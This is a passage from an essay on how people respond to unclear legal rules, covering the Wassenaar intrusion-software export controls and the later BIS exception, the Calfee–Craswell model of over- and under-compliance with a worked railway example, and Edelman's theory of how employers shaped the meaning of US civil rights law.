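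By 12 June BIS had published a set of frequently asked questions to calm the alarm. Some of the answers did narrow the rule. BIS said that exploits themselves needed no licence, and neither did information about how to search for a vulnerability or what caused it. But Bratus went through the answers one by one in July and showed that others confirmed what researchers feared:

- A researcher could send an exploit to a foreign manufacturer without a licence. Information for developing exploits that went with it might need one, unless the researcher expected it to become public. Bratus objected that manufacturers need this explanation to repair the underlying flaw, and that without it they often just block the one sample.
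- Technical data for building an exploit that reliably defeats protections would need a licence. Manufacturers give priority to exactly those flaws, because the protections already take care of the rest.
- A company would need a licence to send its own testing software to a foreign branch.
- BIS knew of no defensive products other than penetration testing tools that the rule would catch. Bratus named malware sandboxes, and tools that deliver an exploit against ransomware to recover the victim's files.

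Even the reassuring answers had limited legal value. BIS states on its *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* page that the information there creates no enforceable rights. An exporter who followed a favourable answer would have depended on officials continuing to agree with it.

BIS received almost 300 comments, and Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "virtually all of them" were negative (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). Some critics supported the aim. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), submitted with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups, called export licensing one potential way to address abuses by repressive governments. The groups asked BIS to exempt mass-market software and to limit the control on technology to transfers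 to governments or for military and police purposes. These groups had campaigned against spyware and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the rule's breadth, so their criticism carries more weight than that of companies selling security products.

### HP and the Tokyo contest

In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard (HP) pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest due to take place in Tokyo that November. HP's Zero Day Initiative normally bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the manufacturer. The organiser, Ruiu, wrote in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (2015) that HP and its lawyers were worried about Japan's version of the controls.

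Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, gave a more specific reason to Threatpost, a security news site. The contest required HP to pass research from the contestant to its own staff and then to the manufacturer in real time, and she said there was "no clear path" to getting licences that fast. HP had probably understood the rule correctly. An unpublished explanation of how to break into a phone is hard to distinguish from technology for developing intrusion software, and the exemption for public information could not apply to a flaw that HP wanted to keep secret until it was fixed.

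The withdrawal is weaker evidence against the Wassenaar wording than it first appears. Ruiu and Timpe both found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's, though both countries were applying the same list. HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring and intended to return. The difference must have come largely from how each country wrote the controls into law and explained them. Ruiu insisted that HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure.

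Ruiu decided to hold the contest anyway and hand the flaws directly to the manufacturers' representatives in Japan, so nobody would need to send them to the United States first.

### Privacy International and the British reading

Privacy International thought much of the alarm was mistaken. It wrote that the controls did not restrict researching or selling exploits, and that nobody would need a licence to report a vulnerability or share a malware sample. The group had checked with BIS, the agency responsible, which said that it did not intend to control exploits and that an American could present one at a conference in Germany without a licence.

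The British example supports this view. The UK had applied the same entries since the start of 2015. Its officials said they did not require licences for zero-day exploits, vulnerability reports, software for unlocking iPhones, or fuzzers, which test a program by feeding it unexpected input. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group that called the American draft a disaster, agreed that BIS had gone further than the UK and left out exemptions in the Wassenaar lists. The controls also seem to have reached some of their targets. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, said it was complying with them, and the German authorities had received licence applications for spyware.

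A good part of the problem in the United States therefore came from drafting by BIS, not by the Wassenaar negotiators. The British reading does not show that the Wassenaar text was sound, however, because researchers' protection depended on officials keeping to their interpretation of its broad words. Privacy International had itself warned since 2013 that the text was ambiguous, and it conceded that the American proposal lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

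### Which fears the text supported

The four-question test for a misreading gives different answers for different fears.

The fear that every exploit would need a licence rested on a misreading. Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, maintained that the rules covered all exploits, but did not explain why when Privacy International asked. Threatpost reported the same claim as fact in its article about HP. Both the Wassenaar wording and BIS's answers contradict the claim. But BIS had encouraged the mistake by announcing a presumption against licences for zero-day capabilities in a rule that was not supposed to cover zero-day exploits.

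Penetration testers, and researchers who shared unpublished techniques with foreign colleagues, had read the rule correctly. BIS confirmed that it covered the testers' products and could cover the techniques the researchers shared. Both groups objected to that result, and fairly, because neither was selling spyware to dictators.

The rule's wording supported malware sandbox makers' fear that it covered their products, and BIS had apparently not considered them. Their fear was reasonable as long as BIS had not addressed it. There was less reason to fear for antivirus programs and ordinary updates, because BIS said the rule did not cover them and the definition requires software designed to defeat a protection. People who write unofficial patches for abandoned industrial systems had more reason to worry, because such patches may have to bypass the original program's safeguards.

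The test cannot be applied to punishment in the United States because the 2015 rule never took effect. Companies had to judge the risk from the text and BIS's statements alone.

### The rewritten list and the American exception

More than a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to stop the rule. Hall reports that on 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had asked the other Wassenaar members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, all 41 members had to agree, and in December 2016 they refused even to narrow the wording. The United States tried again a year later and won most of what the researchers needed.

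The members replaced the reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control" of it, which fits a sandbox that only observes malware much less easily. They excluded software that only carries out updates authorised by the system's owner or operator. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records new definitions of both terms. Vulnerability disclosure, for example, means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Another note preserved each government's right to check that exporters were complying. Because these changes were in the control list itself, researchers no longer had to rely on an official's letter or an FAQ.

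Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American delegation, wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that under the old text, defenders fighting an attack like the 2017 WannaCry worm could have waited days or weeks for export paperwork. Moussouris was defending a deal she had helped to make, but the old wording supports the claim, because defenders in different countries have to exchange technical analysis of the attacker's tools. Hinck was more reserved, because the members had not changed the broad definition of intrusion software, and legitimate tools with uses outside disclosure and incident response could still fall under it.

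BIS took almost four more years to write the American version. It issued an interim rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and a final one that May. The central provision is a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without applying, but withdraws that permission according to the recipient and the use:

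- Nobody may use the exception for destinations under the strictest US embargoes and sanctions.
- Government bodies in countries on several US lists of concern need a licence, apart from a few cases such as the national incident response teams of some friendly states.
- Private recipients in a smaller group of countries, China among them, are eligible for disclosure and incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies there are eligible for most purposes.
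- The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

The last condition comes close to the original purpose. Like the 2014 exfiltration proposal, it depends on permission, so it applies differently to a penetration tester and a secret policeman even when they use the same software.

### Whether the rule has settled practice

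The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. BIS answered the commenters' complaints in the Federal Register (2022). Several found the definition of a government end user vague, so BIS added a detailed list of examples. One company said that it would have to check whether foreign researchers had government ties before discussing flaws with them, which would discourage collaboration. BIS agreed that companies would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement. One commenter called BIS's estimate of the yearly compliance cost, $2,520, a gross underestimate, but no commenter supplied a better figure.

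BIS has now clearly answered the main fears of 2015. In its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), it says that a researcher may privately send a foreign manufacturer an exploit and its explanation if the purpose is to fix the flaw. This time the control list supports the FAQ. A company may also send testing tools to its own branches in any country not under embargo.

Some cases remain difficult. The exception covers an American specialist who trains the incident response staff of a Chinese partner company, but the specialist may need a licence if Chinese officials attend. The exclusions also do not cover researchers who routinely share information with colleagues who have no responsibility for a repair. BIS says that most such information falls outside the controls anyway, but these researchers must still decide whether a particular write-up counts as technology for developing intrusion software.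 Bratus raised this question in 2015, and it now arises in fewer situations.

Lawyers were unenthusiastic about the exception. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of transactions, and Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* described it as a complex set of rules. DLA Piper wrote this before BIS published the FAQs and simplified the text, but a small security firm without an export lawyer could still find it easier to stop dealing with Chinese researchers than to work out which of them the exception covers.

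As of August 2026, the exception had not changed since BIS revised it in May 2022, according to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The fall in comments suggests that the redrafting removed most of the objections, but it is only indirect evidence of what researchers now share across borders, because some may have stopped sharing without telling BIS.

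## The view that caution is rational when the standard is unclear

A security researcher who cannot tell whether a write-up counts as controlled technology may decide not to send it to a foreign colleague. This decision does not imply that the researcher misread the rule. When the law is unclear and a wrong guess could have serious consequences, staying well inside the probable limit can be the best choice, even for someone who would have won in court.

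Calfee and Craswell modeled this intuition in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, later published as Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The model supports the intuition only in part. Uncertainty gives people a reason to hold back, but it also gives them a chance of going too far without penalty, and either effect can be larger.

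### How doubt changes the calculation

In a simplified version of their example, a railway runs $x$ trains a day past fields that its sparks may set alight. The railway's benefit, $B(x)$, grows by less with each added train, while the expected fire damage to the farmers, $L(x)$, grows by more. The best level for society is $x^*$, where one more train would add as much to the railway's benefit as to the farmers' expected damage, so $B'(x^*) = L'(x^*)$.

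The law sets a limit, $z$, on the number of trains. A railway that stays within the limit pays nothing, but one that exceeds it pays for all the expected damage, including the part that a lawful number of trains would have caused. If the railway knows the limit is $x^*$, it will run exactly $x^*$ trains.

Now suppose that the law asks only for "reasonable" care, so the railway does not learn $z$ until a court rules. It knows only how likely each value is. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that $z$ lies below $x$, which is the chance that a railway running $x$ trains will have to pay. Its expected profit is

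$$P(x) = B(x) - F(x)L(x)$$

and the effect of adding a little more activity is

$$P'(x) = B'(x) - F(x)L'(x) - F'(x)L(x).$$

At $x^*$, $B'$ equals $L'$, so the railway's incentive there is

$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*).$$

The term $[1-F(x^*)]L'(x^*)$ reflects the railway's chance of escaping liability. An extra train adds $L'(x^*)$ of damage, and with probability $1-F(x^*)$ the court finds the railway within the limit and the farmers bear that damage. This encourages the railway to run more trains, just as a low chance of conviction weakens the deterrence of crime.

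An extra train raises the chance of liability by $F'(x^*)$, and a liable railway pays the whole of $L(x^*)$, so the term $F'(x^*)L(x^*)$ pushes the railway towards running fewer trains. If the total is negative, the railway gains by running fewer than $x^*$ trains, which is over-compliance, and if it is positive, the railway gains by running more, which is under-compliance.

Calfee and Craswell show that conduct can move away from $x^*$ even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. When expected damage is proportional to the activity, this balanced uncertainty usually produces caution. The exception is an activity where the best policy removes almost all the risk, because so little expected damage remains at $x^*$ that violating the standard costs little.

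### A worked example

Let $B(x) = 20x - x^2/2$ and $L(x) = x^2/2$. Then $B'(x) = 20 - x$ and $L'(x) = x$, so $x^* = 10$. At that level the expected damage is 50, and one more train would add about 10. Suppose that the court will put the limit somewhere between $10-w$ and $10+w$, with every value equally likely, so that $w$ measures the doubt. The chance of liability at 10 trains is one half, and it rises by $1/(2w)$ with each extra train. The incentive at $x^*$ is therefore

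$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 - \tfrac{1}{2w}\times 50 = 5 - \tfrac{25}{w}.$$

It is zero when $w = 5$. With less doubt than that the railway is too cautious, and with more it is too lax.

If $w = 2$, the limit lies between 8 and 12. Setting $P'(x)$ to zero gives $3x^2 - 8x - 160 = 0$, and the railway runs about 8.8 trains. If $w = 8$, the limit lies between 2 and 18, the equation becomes $3x^2 + 28x - 640 = 0$, and the railway runs about 10.7 trains.

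Liability costs the railway about 50. When $w$ is 2, dropping one train from around 10 lowers the chance of liability by 25 percentage points, which is worth about 12.5. When $w$ is 8, dropping one train lowers the chance by only about 6 points, which is worth about 3. The railway can then do little to protect itself from liability, and it still has an even chance of paying nothing.

When the doubt $w$ is below about 1.5, the railway runs $10-w$ trains, the most it can be certain is lawful. The number of trains falls to about 8.5 when $w$ is 1.5, then rises as $w$ grows further.

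Society loses little here. The net benefit, $B(x) - L(x)$, is 100 at the ideal level, 98.5 when $w$ is 2 and 99.6 when $w$ is 8. But these figures hold only if the railway can trim its timetable. A hospital that cannot scale a study back by a tenth may have to abandon it, and the same degree of caution then causes a much larger loss.

### How the penalty's starting point matters

The caution comes from the jump in the penalty at the limit. Suppose instead that a railway over the limit pays only for the damage beyond what a lawful railway would have caused, $L(x) - L(z)$. The penalty for a slight breach is then slight. Writing $f(z)$ for the probability density of the limit, expected profit becomes

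$$P(x) = B(x) - \int_0^x [L(x)-L(z)]\,f(z)\,dz$$

and its rate of change is $B'(x) - F(x)L'(x)$. At $x^*$ that leaves only $[1-F(x^*)]L'(x^*)$, which can never be negative. The motive for caution has gone, because a railway just over the line pays almost nothing and so gains almost nothing from making sure that it stays under. The chance of escape remains, so the railway under-complies. In the example it runs about 11.2 trains when $w$ is 2 and 12.2 when $w$ is 8.

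According to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on legal error, which of these penalties applies in accident law depends on whether a careless driver must pay for harm that would have happened even at the lawful speed.

A legislator could also choose a starting penalty between nothing and the whole damage. If a railway that has barely crossed the line pays $D$, and the penalty rises from there at the rate of the extra damage, the value that removes the distortion is

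$$D^* = \frac{1-F(x^*)}{F'(x^*)}\,L'(x^*).$$

In the example this is $10w$, which is 20 when $w$ is 2 and 80 when $w$ is 8. The first figure is well below the 50 the railway would otherwise pay. Lawmakers who worry about excessive caution could therefore cut the penalty for marginal breaches and keep severe penalties for gross breaches.

The model also undermines the traditional advice to raise penalties in proportion to the chance of escape. At 10 trains the railway escapes half the time, so the advice would be to double the penalty. But doubling it cuts the railway to 8 trains when $w$ is 2, and when $w$ is 8 it turns a slightly lax railway into a cautious one that runs about 8.5. The multiplier that would produce 10 trains is about 0.57 when $w$ is 2 and 1.23 when $w$ is 8.

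Loosening the text is an alternative, but Calfee and Craswell find that conduct generally moves by less than the text does. With $w$ at 2, a court would have to centre its standard on 12 trains for the railway to run 10. They also describe a rule that removes the distortion altogether, in which the state charges firms above the limit and pays those below it, but every law-abiding firm would then have to go to court to collect its money.

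Data protection fines fall somewhere between these designs. Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to consider the gravity of a breach, which should make the penalty for a marginal breach small. But a data protection officer who thinks only of the maximum fine believes the penalty jumps sharply at the line, and acts on that belief. Risk aversion adds to the effect. The railway in Calfee and Craswell's example cares only about averages, and they show that under the whole-damage penalty a risk-averse party will be even more cautious.

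In the model, however, an actor who faces a known numerical limit has no reason to leave a margin and goes right up to it, as chip companies do when they redesign a product to fall just under a published threshold.

### When the person who decides does not share the benefit

The railway both collects the benefit and pays the penalty. In a university or a company, a lawyer, data protection officer or ethics board often approves an activity that benefits somebody else. Calfee and Craswell do not cover this case, but a small extension of their model would.

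Let the decision-maker receive a share $s$ of the benefit but bear the whole penalty. The incentive at $x^*$ becomes

$$[s-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*),$$

which in the example is $10s - 5 - 25/w$. If $s$ is one half or less, this is negative however great the doubt. A decision-maker with a fifth of the benefit allows 8 trains when $w$ is 2 and about 6.1 when $w$ is 8. More doubt now makes the decision stricter, because escaping a penalty brings little reward to somebody who gains little from the activity.

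| Doubt ($w$) | Railway, whole-damage penalty | Railway, gradual penalty | Decision-maker with a fifth of the benefit, whole-damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

An officer who bears a tenth of the penalty and receives a tenth of the benefit chooses as the railway would, because only the ratio of the two shares matters. The extension therefore predicts caution only where an officer's share of the blame exceeds their share of the gain. That seems likely for the French data protection officers who refuse recorded consent and for ethics boards that hold up low-risk studies, though nobody has measured either share.

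Langevoort and Rasmussen (1997), in *Skewing the Results*, argue that the imbalance is built into legal advice. A client who drops a deal on a lawyer's warning usually never finds out whether the warning was excessive, but if a court strikes down a deal the lawyer approved, the client knows at once whom to blame. Lawyers also profit when a deal can go ahead but only with more legal work. Langevoort and Rasmussen expect the most exaggeration where a risk is noticeable but unlikely, because large risks need no exaggeration and tiny ones are hard to exaggerate.

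They offer no data, and they write about business lawyers in sizable firms who bill by the hour. A salaried data protection officer earns nothing extra by prolonging a project but still faces the uneven blame, and a university is no more able than a business client to notice an unnecessary refusal.

Langevoort and Rasmussen think that competition among lawyers makes over-cautious advice worse, even though a client can always ask another lawyer, because a firm that lives by its reputation fears a visible mistake above all. They allow for exceptions, such as when a client makes clear that it wants to go as close to the legal limit as possible, or when rival lawyers will read the advice. In those cases, competition could favour bolder readings, and clients would move towards under-compliance.

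Some theoretical work supports the idea that doubt encourages bolder positions. Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), as summarised in Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, used simulations to argue that when the law is less certain, people settle for legal positions that are less likely to win. That fits the railway that faces great doubt, and it fits a self-interested taxpayer better than a compliance officer. But simulations cannot show whether real advisers become stricter or looser over time.

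### What happens in the laboratory

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the central prediction by varying how unpredictable a legal threshold was. Participants were too cautious when the threshold was slightly unpredictable and went too far when it was very unpredictable. Fewer participants made the compliant choice as the threshold became more unpredictable. The railway example shows the same pattern.

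Hoeppner and Lyhs also found that even minimal variation in the threshold made individual behaviour erratic, so the standard no longer coordinated what people did. The model does not predict this. A regulator who saw this pattern in the field could easily mistake it for widespread misreading.

The experiment tests how people respond to odds already worked out for them. Baker and Raskolnikov point out that participants moved a slider and saw the payoff for each position in numbers and as a graph. Participants did not have to read a statute or guess at a court's view. Real officers rarely have their payoffs laid out this way, so the results support the model's arithmetic more than its description of legal work.

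### Why firms dislike doubt even when it does not make them cautious

Companies often complain that a rule is vague, but Baker and Raskolnikov's model gives a reason not to take such complaints as a sign of over-compliance. They accept the earlier findings on compliance and ask instead whether uncertainty about a rule leaves a firm better or worse off.

Their example is a cattle feedlot under the US Clean Water Act. A small feedlot needs a permit if the regulator decides it is a "significant contributor" of pollution. Suppose the feedlot captures half of its waste, and the regulator pursues the worst offenders first, so the chance of enforcement equals the shortfall. If the regulator is certain to require half, the feedlot is safe. If the regulator is equally likely to require a quarter or three quarters, the average requirement is the same, but the feedlot falls short by a quarter half the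 time, so its overall chance of enforcement is one in eight. It gains nothing when it captures more than required. Uncertainty also harms the feedlot if the regulator punishes every breach but scales the fine to the shortfall.

Other kinds of uncertainty are harmless in the model. A firm that cares only about averages is indifferent between an inspection rate of 20% and one that is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The same is true of uncertainty about the size of the fine. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that a government should clarify what the law requires before it clarifies how often it inspects.

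Baker and Raskolnikov also describe a case in which doubt helps the firm. When an activity needs approval in advance, a cautious regulator approves only applications that clear the standard by a wide margin. Suppose the chance of approval equals that margin. A feedlot that exactly meets a known standard of one half is never approved, but if the standard is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters, the same feedlot has a one-in-eight chance. Researchers who apply to France's data protection authority and exporters who apply for licences face a similar situation. However, the model leaves out the harm from waiting, which is considerable for the French researchers. Baker and Raskolnikov's evidence that regulators are this cautious comes mainly from private conversations with practising lawyers and former officials.

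Proponents of this view have better support for their claim that firms want clarity. The accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, and three quarters said yes. Saying yes in a survey committed them to nothing, though, and managers who simply dislike risk would give the same answer. Even so, a penalty that rises from zero produces laxity in Calfee and Craswell's model and harms the firm in Baker and Raskolnikov's. A company can therefore fall short of the law's intended standard and still sincerely complain that the law is too vague.

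### Whether doubt can improve the law

Some economists argue that a rule holding everyone to one standard works better when people are somewhat unsure what it requires. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) note that taking care costs some people more than others. When people know the standard exactly, nearly all do exactly what it requires, including those who could easily do more. When they are unsure, each weighs the risk against their own costs. In one of the paper's calculations, a little doubt raised the total cost of accidents and precautions because people over-complied, moderate doubt lowered it almost to the ideal, and great doubt raised it again.

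Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people judge what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances. Someone who finds it easy to take care tends to assume that others do too, and so expects the law to demand more. This helps only while people guess honestly. They concede that people who confuse what is legal with what suits them would be led in the wrong direction, and that the operator of a dangerous plant may think its level of danger is normal.

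*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) takes a more favourable view of uncertainty, using an example from EU competition law, which exempts certain agreements between firms with market shares below 30%. Officials may well measure a market differently from the firm. A company with a 25% share and little to gain from an agreement may drop it in case officials put its share above 30%, while a company with a 35% share and much to gain may go ahead. If the agreements that firms value most are also the ones that benefit society, uncertainty separates good agreements from bad ones better than a precise threshold does. In Lang's numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty raised welfare by between 30% and 305% compared with certainty.

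Lang finds that a little doubt helps, while Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find that it hurts. Their results differ because they model different choices. Lang's companies can only go ahead or not, while Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's drivers and manufacturers can take a little more care to be safe. A hospital deciding whether to run a study is like Lang's company, and one deciding how many safeguards to add is like the manufacturer.

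Lang's argument that doubt separates valuable projects from trivial ones also depends on the decision-maker benefiting from the valuable ones. A data protection officer who gains nothing from either will refuse both just as readily. This seriously limits the argument in the organisations where over-compliance is most often reported.

Lang suggests pairing a general standard with specific exceptions such as safe harbours, and does not recommend writing vague rules on purpose. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, prefers steady, moderate uncertainty to large swings between clarity and confusion. European advice on reusing data for research is an example of a swing, from cautious in 2020 to permissive in 2026. Muchmore also warns that calls for legal certainty are often really arguments about who should benefit and who should bear the burden.

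### What the model leaves out

Calfee and Craswell assume that people know how likely each reading of the law is. Belitz, Engert and Michl argue in *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* that lawyers' estimates of how a court will rule will often vary widely and depend heavily on each lawyer's own opinion of the case. If so, two officers with the same incentives could reach opposite decisions on the same project. This may be why European institutions interpret the same health data law differently, even if their attitudes to risk are the same.

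The model also assumes that enforcement stays the same when penalties change. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), a discussion paper that combines theory with a laboratory experiment, suggests that when the law is unclear, higher fines may make enforcers less willing to punish, which weakens the deterrent. An officer who judges the danger by the maximum fine may therefore be overestimating it.

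An organisation can reduce its uncertainty about a rule by paying for advice, asking the regulator or going to court, although the argument for caution also treats that uncertainty as fixed. Lang notes that a firm that tests an uncertain rule bears the penalty alone, while every other firm learns from the ruling. Each firm therefore has a reason to let another go first, and an unclear rule can stay unclear for years.

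The model also cannot be used to tell whether a particular officer refused a project through misunderstanding or calculation. Training should change the conduct of an officer who misunderstood, but one who calculated will become less cautious only when the penalty, the doubt about the standard or the officer's share of the benefit changes.

Finally, courts in the model choose their standard without looking at what firms do. If a judge instead asks what most firms in the trade consider reasonable, one firm's caution becomes evidence of what the law requires of the others.

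## The view that organisations create the rule's meaning

After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Over the following decades, judges deciding discrimination cases came to accept these arrangements as signs that an employer was obeying the Act. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called this process legal endogeneity because part of the law's meaning originates inside the organisations it governs.

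Edelman's theory makes it harder to say that practitioners have misread a law. She argues that an ambiguous law has no settled meaning when organisations begin to apply it, and that their practice helps to settle it. European regulators, by contrast, assume that the GDPR has a correct reading, and Calfee and Craswell assume that a court will eventually announce the railway's limit.

### An undefined word and a ready-made solution

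The Civil Rights Act made it illegal for employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not define discrimination. If an employer gave every applicant the same written test and far more black applicants than white ones failed, the employer could not tell from the Act's text whether this was lawful. The Supreme Court did not answer that question until 1971, when it held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such a test was illegal unless it related to the job.

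Edelman's 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" set out three conditions that give organisations more influence over a law's meaning. The law is ambiguous, it regulates their procedures rather than their results, and its enforcement is weak (summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, 2024). The Civil Rights Act fitted these conditions well. Its enforcement was weak because, until 1972, the federal agency responsible for it could investigate complaints and try to settle them but could not take a private employer to court.

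Employers turned to personnel managers and lawyers, who had a stake in the answer. *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) reviews several studies of what these groups wrote in their professional journals. The managers and lawyers amplified the legal risk of the civil rights laws and presented their own procedures as a defence against it. When the laws became more controversial, management consultants began to promote "diversity management" instead, as a way to make a varied workforce more loyal and productive.

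In *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) studied one of these solutions, the internal grievance procedure, which lets employees complain of discrimination without going to court. They call the case for it a "rational myth", meaning a plausible story about the right response to a law. The story was appealing because a company hearing resembles a trial in the public legal system. Employers believed the procedure would protect them from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination.

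The business lawyers Langevoort and Rasmussen describe also exaggerate risk, but their clients could in principle check the advice against the law. In Edelman's theory, a consultant's wrong advice can become right if enough employers follow it.

### How the procedures spread

Edelman's evidence on employers comes mainly from event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organisation is to adopt a practice in a given year if it has not already done so. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) applied this method to the personnel practices of 52 organisations and concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers responded by extending due process to their staff. The 1992 article used a national survey of 346 organisations to model how employers created symbols of compliance, such as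 special offices and rules, and how these became standard.

Other sociologists found a similar pattern. In *The Legalization of the Workplace*, Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues (1994) studied why nearly 300 American employers gave non-union staff disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures between 1955 and 1985. Uncertainty about the government's equal opportunity mandates and the influence of the personnel professions predicted adoption better than the employers' internal structure or position in the labour market.

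These studies are stronger evidence of when employers adopted these measures than of why. An employer that set up a grievance procedure in 1975 might have been copying its peers, following professional fashion or taking a sensible precaution against lawsuits. Counts of offices and procedures also do not show how staff used them, and Gilad criticises this line of research for rarely looking inside organisations to find out.

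The Act did not require grievance procedures, so an employer that adopted one did more than the binding text required. If the procedure left hiring and promotion unchanged, the employer also defeated the Act's purpose. An employer can therefore over-comply on paper while following only the letter of the Act. A regulator who saw only the paperwork might think the employer was too careful.

### What the courts accepted

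The courts did not immediately accept the employers' account. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it was not liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure, which the employee had not used. The Supreme Court disagreed. The bank's policy did not mention sexual harassment, and its procedure apparently required employees to complain first to their supervisor, in this case the alleged harasser.

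Twelve years later, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court gave employers much of what the bank had wanted. An employer can now defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. An employer cannot use this defence if the supervisor's harassment ended in dismissal, demotion or something similar. The defence does not require a complaint procedure, but having one is the obvious way to show reasonable care.

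Lower courts had been moving in the same direction. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of structures such as anti-harassment policies and evaluation procedures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Using the same data, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining whether they worked.

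That result may overstate the effect of deference. A judge who already thinks an employee's case is weak may mention the company's policy as one more reason to dismiss it. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that end in settlement. The trend over time is harder to explain this way, although employers also had more policies for judges to cite in 1999 than in 1965.

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) combines these findings into a full account and adds what happens between a policy's adoption and litigation. Managers rework legal ideas to suit the business, and lawyers for both sides come to share the managers' view of what a fair employer looks like. Edelman notes that nearly all American companies now have anti-discrimination policies, while women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. This gap alone doesn't prove the policies have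 no effect, because schooling, family responsibilities and past discrimination also affect careers, and the gap might have been wider without the policies.

The history complicates the four-question test for a misreading. In 1986 the wording of the Act did not support an employer who believed that a grievance procedure was a defence, and the Supreme Court rejected a strong version of the belief that year. By 1998 the belief was largely correct, although Congress had not written it into the Act. The test therefore gives different results for the two years, partly because so many employers had acted on the belief.

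### One rule inside one organisation

Edelman's studies mostly treat each employer as a single actor. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, looked at people within organisations, using fieldwork on safety rules from 2001 to 2010. Gray worked more than 1,000 hours over five months on the production line of a Canadian steel plant, and interviewed 158 truck drivers from 68 companies at three American truck stops. Silbey and a team spent six years watching a university in the eastern United States build a safety system for its laboratories.

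Gray and Silbey found that staff saw the regulator as a threat to their jobs, an ally in getting the work done properly, or an obstacle who did not understand the work. Each person's view depended on their expertise, their autonomy and how often they dealt with regulators.

| Position | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | View of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory production worker | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
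| Laboratory technician | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
| Company truck driver | High | Medium | Medium | Threat or obstacle |
| Professor | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| University lawyer | Low to high | High | Low | Threat or obstacle |
| University safety officer | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

The university's lawyer and its safety officers were both responsible for compliance, yet they treated the same legal document differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected the laboratories and recorded no spill or environmental damage, but it faulted the university for having no documented system for managing hazards. The two sides settled on a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that required the university to build such a system.

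Among other things, the decree called for a pollution prevention programme, but the committee designing the system could not tell exactly what that meant. The safety officers asked the EPA's lawyers whether an inventory of chemicals, research into less toxic solvents and a scheme to encourage their use would be enough. The lawyers would not dictate the details, but they explained what other institutions had done and what had worked. The officers came to see the decree as leaving room for several designs.

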